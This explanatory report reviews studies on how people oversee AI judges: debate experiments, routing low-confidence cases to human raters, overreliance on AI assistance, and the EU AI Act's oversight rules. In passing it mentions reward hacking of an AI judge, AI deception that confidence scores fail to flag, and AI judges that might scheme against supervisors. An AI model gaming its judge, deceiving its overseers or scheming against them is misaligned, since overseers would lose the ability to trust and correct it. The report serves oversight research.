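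CriticGPT also criticised ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. Where it reported a problem, people who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem was serious. Without critiques, a second rater lowered the rating of such answers enough to imply a serious problem only 6% of the time. Human raters evidently miss many problems, although in some of the 24% of cases, people may have believed a critique that was wrong.

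*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes CriticGPT's successor, an AI reviewer that now checks every proposed code change at OpenAI. By October 2025, it was also handling more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. It can search the whole program and run the code. OpenAI deliberately made it report fewer possible bugs, because engineers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. The AI therefore selects which problems to bring to a person's attention, and the researchers worry that teams will treat a clean review as a guarantee.

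### Debate before a human judge

In the best-known debate experiment, reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), AIs debated questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. Each question had two possible answers. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine.

| Judge, without the story | No help | One AI adviser | Debate |
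|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate helped both human and AI judges, and the humans judged debates more accurately. In tests with AI judges, verdicts became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive. A persuasive argument for a wrong answer apparently misleads judges less when an equally persuasive opponent argues against it.

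However, an AI that could read the story answered 92.5% of the questions correctly alone. If its developers could trust that AI, asking it directly would have worked at least as well as having a person judge a debate. Debate is useful when they can't trust it, and the experiment imitated that situation by making one debater defend a false answer every time.

Hiding the story also made the judges' problem easier than the one people will face when overseeing AI, because a judge can understand a quotation from a story they haven't read but gains less from seeing a line of a proof they can't follow. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debates without hidden information in 2024 and found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer without one.

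Carro and colleagues' own study, from October 2026, had Claude Opus 4.5 debate itself on unfamiliar scientific topics. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading a debate to 57.6% after it. A single adviser didn't help. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Judgments made with at least 85% confidence after a debate were right three times out of four, but they made up little more than a quarter of the total.

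GPT-5.2 was right 84.9% of the time before any debate and 90.4% after one. Comparing it with the people is unfair to them, because the researchers selected participants so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. Even so, the gap of more than 30 points after the debate is too large to ignore. Another AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, fell from 85.3% to 78.9% after debate, though that drop could be due to chance.

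Across these studies, people seem to have lost their lead over AI as judges of debates. In 2024 they scored 12 points higher than AI judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people scored 70.1% and GPT-4o 69.8%, while AI judges told to adopt a human persona reached 78.5%. By 2026, GPT-5.2 was far ahead of people. The tasks differ, so this is only a rough trend, but it is what we would expect if AI judges improve and people don't.

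Stronger debaters may also be harder to supervise. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites Joshua Engels and colleagues' study of four oversight games. Debate worked best of the four for a given gap in ability between supervisor and supervised system, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

In one of the most encouraging recent results, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that a model trained through debates before an AI judge exploited the judge's mistakes less than one trained on ordinary AI feedback. The result involved no human judge, so debate may be useful even without the human judges it was meant to help.

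### Handing people the doubtful cases

Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* is the best evidence that a human judge can improve a stronger AI judge. The task was to decide whether sentences written by the AI model Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each of 1,918 sentences 50 times. Its confidence in each verdict was the share of the 50 attempts that agreed.

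The AI was right on 87.7% of all the sentences, and a majority vote of human raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3% of the time. Having people judge just those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When the raters could also see evidence the AI had found, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

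Both gains may be slightly overestimated, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result, and some raters in the last experiment had practised in earlier ones. Routing was also essential, since people who rated every sentence with the AI's help never did better than the AI.

The researchers tried nine kinds of help on the doubtful sentences. Only search results with selected quotations, shown without the AI's reasoning or verdict, significantly raised overall accuracy. With this help, raters' accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, and was no worse where it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% where the AI was right, but made raters significantly worse where it was wrong. Showing the AI's verdict with a confidence score also led raters to rely too much on the AI. Two opposing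 AI arguments, a simple form of debate, had no detectable effect on accuracy, perhaps because raters skipped the long text.

Once raters had more practice, even the best form of help stopped working, and the full display with verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were without help.

Rishub Jain, who co-led that study, also led two follow-ups on harder and more varied tasks.

| Study | People alone | AI alone | Combined |
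|---|---|---|---|
| *Human-AI Complementarity* | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.3%, or 91.3% with evidence |
| Xu and colleagues | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Shi and colleagues | 62.5% | 65.3% | On average 0.3 points below the better one |

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of 0.4 points, but the study had far too few cases to tell whether the gain was real. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, model, type of help and confidence measure. The average gain was slightly negative, even after they picked the best routing rule for each combination with hindsight.

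Routing failed mainly because the AI was often confident when it was wrong. Overseers most need a warning in cases of deception, but on Xu and colleagues' three deception tests, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at predicting whether its answers were right.

The 12.7% opportunity that Shi and colleagues found is also less promising than it looks. People were right on 37% of the cases that Sonnet got wrong, but on a yes-or-no question, random guessing would be right on half of them. So some of the opportunity is luck, which no routing rule can exploit. The researchers left out tasks that AI already does well, so the opportunity in ordinary work is probably smaller.

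### When help makes people repeat the AI's errors

Help from AI can raise people's accuracy while making them less useful as a check on it. Shi and colleagues showed some raters the AI's three most likely answers, with a short argument for each. These raters were 7.3 points more accurate than unaided raters where Sonnet was right, but where it was wrong, they were only 20.6% accurate, compared with 36.7% for unaided raters. Raters with help also recognised fewer of the unsafe plans by AI agents (81.2%) than those without it (89.7%). The researchers warn that these comparisons don't prove that the help caused the differences.

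Showing raters alternative answers rarely helped them when the AI's first choice was wrong. On a set of conversations in which an AI might be lying, raters who picked an answer from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time when it was listed below a wrong first choice, even though they couldn't see how the AI had ranked the answers.

In Xu and colleagues' study, splitting the work into smaller questions helped with reading and fact-finding but not with detecting deception. When the AI that wrote the questions divided up a conversation about gardening, it asked people to check the gardening advice, but not whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

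### Judging safety research

People still appear to be better than AI at choosing between research proposals. The TASTE benchmark, by Baig and colleagues, contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and scored them again, and the benchmark includes only the pairs on which they reported strong confidence. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while people agreed with them an estimated 77% of the time.

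With 92 pairs, the 95% interval around 60% runs from about 50% to 70%, so the model may have done little better than guessing.

But the benchmark measures agreement with experts, which favours people. A model that was better than the experts at predicting which experiment would succeed would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. Baig and colleagues could check who was right by running both experiments in some of the pairs. A commenter on their online post estimated that the experts had spent only about ten minutes per proposal, and pointed out that the model had done little reasoning and could not search the web. With more time, the experts and the model might both judge differently.

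### Why keep a less accurate judge?

Checking an answer can be much easier than producing one. Solving a hard 3-SAT puzzle may take a very long time, but anyone can check a proposed solution by going through the conditions one by one. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains that research on scalable oversight generally assumes problems like this, where the AI can supply something that lets a weaker judge confirm its answer. In theory, debate extends this to problems whose solutions are too long for the judge to check in full, because the debaters narrow their dispute to a step that the judge can check.

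But if a check is easy enough for a person, a machine can usually do it too. Lean, for example, verifies the steps of a proof more reliably than any mathematician. Trębacz and colleagues found that their AI reviewer could catch a large share of known serious bugs with a small fraction of the computation that went into writing the code. So easy checking is a good reason to require that answers come with a check, but a weak reason to have a person perform it. People are still needed to confirm that the check tests the right thing.

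People also make mistakes when checking claims. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) bases its guarantees on two rates: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person does the check wrongly. Suppose these are 20% and 10%. A false claim then passes one check at most 30% of the time, and passes five independent checks at most 0.24% of the time. But if every mistaken check counts against the claim, a true claim passes all five only 59% of the time. If the person makes the same mistake every time, repeating the check doesn't help.

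People are also worth keeping because their errors differ from the AI's. Shi and colleagues measured an error correlation of 0.41 between people and AI, compared with 0.60 between Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini. In Xu and colleagues' tests, people noticed signs of everyday fraud and manipulation, while AI was better at technical threats. But a much weaker judge can improve individual verdicts only if the correlation is very low, as the earlier result on error correlation implies. Looking for systematic faults doesn't require a correlation that low.

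For example, suppose an AI judge always approves answers that cite a certain kind of invented source. A person flags 60% of those answers but also 20% of sound ones, so she is a much worse judge than the AI overall. If she reviews 50 approved answers of each kind, she will flag about 30 of the bad ones and 10 of the good ones, which is enough to show something is wrong. Investigating her flags would improve the AI judge, even though replacing its verdicts with hers would make the ratings worse.

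This works only if someone compares the right groups. If invented sources appear in ten of 1,000 approved answers, the reviewer will flag about six of them, along with 198 sound answers. She must also be able to see the fault, and she must judge each answer before the AI can influence her. A second AI from another company could do part of the same job, but if its training data and methods are similar, it may have the same fault. The correlation of 0.60 suggests this is a real danger.

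*Human-AI Complementarity* adds that AI judges may one day scheme against their supervisors. People can scheme too, but institutions have long experience guarding against it. This is a good reason not to hand all the judging to AI, but it doesn't enable an overseer to detect a scheme.

People are also the source of the preferences that AI is supposed to serve. The DeepMind researchers argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI about what people want, and that AI will have to keep asking them because their values change. This argument is convincing for choosing goals but less so for judging results, because a person may know that she wants a safe bridge without being able to tell whether a design is safe. Hired raters may also want different things from the people who will use the AI, and an AI that argues well can change what a rater approves.

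Finally, someone has to answer for a decision. A court can't punish a program, and a patient may want a doctor who can explain and defend the treatment. But making someone accountable doesn't make her able to find errors. If she signs off on decisions she can't realistically check, she mainly takes the blame for them. It would be fairer to hold the company or hospital responsible for choosing the system and testing whether its checks work.

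### What the law asks

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it.

The Act originally said this duty would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to no later than December 2027 for those systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duty applies to hiring systems today only if no such delay became law before the original date.

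Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, had criticised rules of this kind before the Act passed. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and concluded that they require people to do things the evidence suggests people can't do. Worse, a person's presence can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable. Green wants agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit that evidence to public review.

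The DeepMind experiments support his first point. The display warned raters in several places that the AI's information could be misleading, but those who saw its reasoning and verdict still relied on it too much. Being aware of the risk, as Article 14 requires, did not prevent overreliance. Raters who saw only evidence did avoid it, at least until practice made the evidence redundant, so oversight isn't hopeless.

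*Human-AI Complementarity* describes complementarity as a requirement for effective oversight under Article 14, but the article doesn't require it. Article 14 aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it includes no test of whether the person improves the AI's decisions. A company could therefore appoint trained overseers with a working stop button and still not know whether they ever catch an error.

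### Designing for the day people stop helping

Anyone who relies on human judges should measure what they add by giving the same cases to the AI judge alone and to an AI-assisted person, then counting the AI errors the person corrects and the correct AI verdicts the person overturns. Overall accuracy can hide a problem, as it did in Shi and colleagues' study, where raters became better at agreeing with the AI when it was right but worse at catching its mistakes.

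The test has to include errors that the AI makes confidently, because a system that sends people only the AI's low-confidence answers would never show them these errors. Planting faults helps because researchers then know the right answer without depending on the AI or an expert to find it. OpenAI's programmers, for example, hid bugs that an AI critic missed at least some of the time. But planted faults may differ from the errors AI makes naturally, so people who find them could still miss the AI's own errors.

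Such tests need many cases. If a person corrects 3% of the AI's verdicts and changes another 1% from right to wrong, it takes about 800 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. Xu and colleagues saw a gain of 0.4 percentage points in 952 cases. To have the same chance of detecting a gain of that size, they would have needed about 7,000 cases, assuming people corrected 0.9% of the verdicts and made 0.5% wrong.

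The display should show evidence first and withhold the AI's verdict at least until the rater has recorded her own. Telling raters afterwards which answers were right may help them learn when to trust the AI, although Berger and colleagues' evidence for this is tentative. Both choices need retesting, because DeepMind's best form of help stopped working as the raters improved.

The whole test should then be repeated for every new generation of the AI judge and the AI it supervises, because a threshold that sends the right cases to people may no longer do so a year later. The DeepMind researchers expect this testing to get harder, because experts will become less able to supply reliable answers as AI overtakes them. Tasks with outcomes that anyone can observe later, such as forecasts, will remain usable for longer.

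An organisation should also decide in advance what it will do when the human judge no longer adds value. It could move people from judging individual cases to auditing groups of them, use several AI judges with different training, or accept only work that comes with a machine-checkable proof or test. For tasks where none of these is good enough, it could limit what the AI may do. Without such a plan, the organisation may keep the human judge because removing her looks reckless, and still rely on a safeguard that no longer works.
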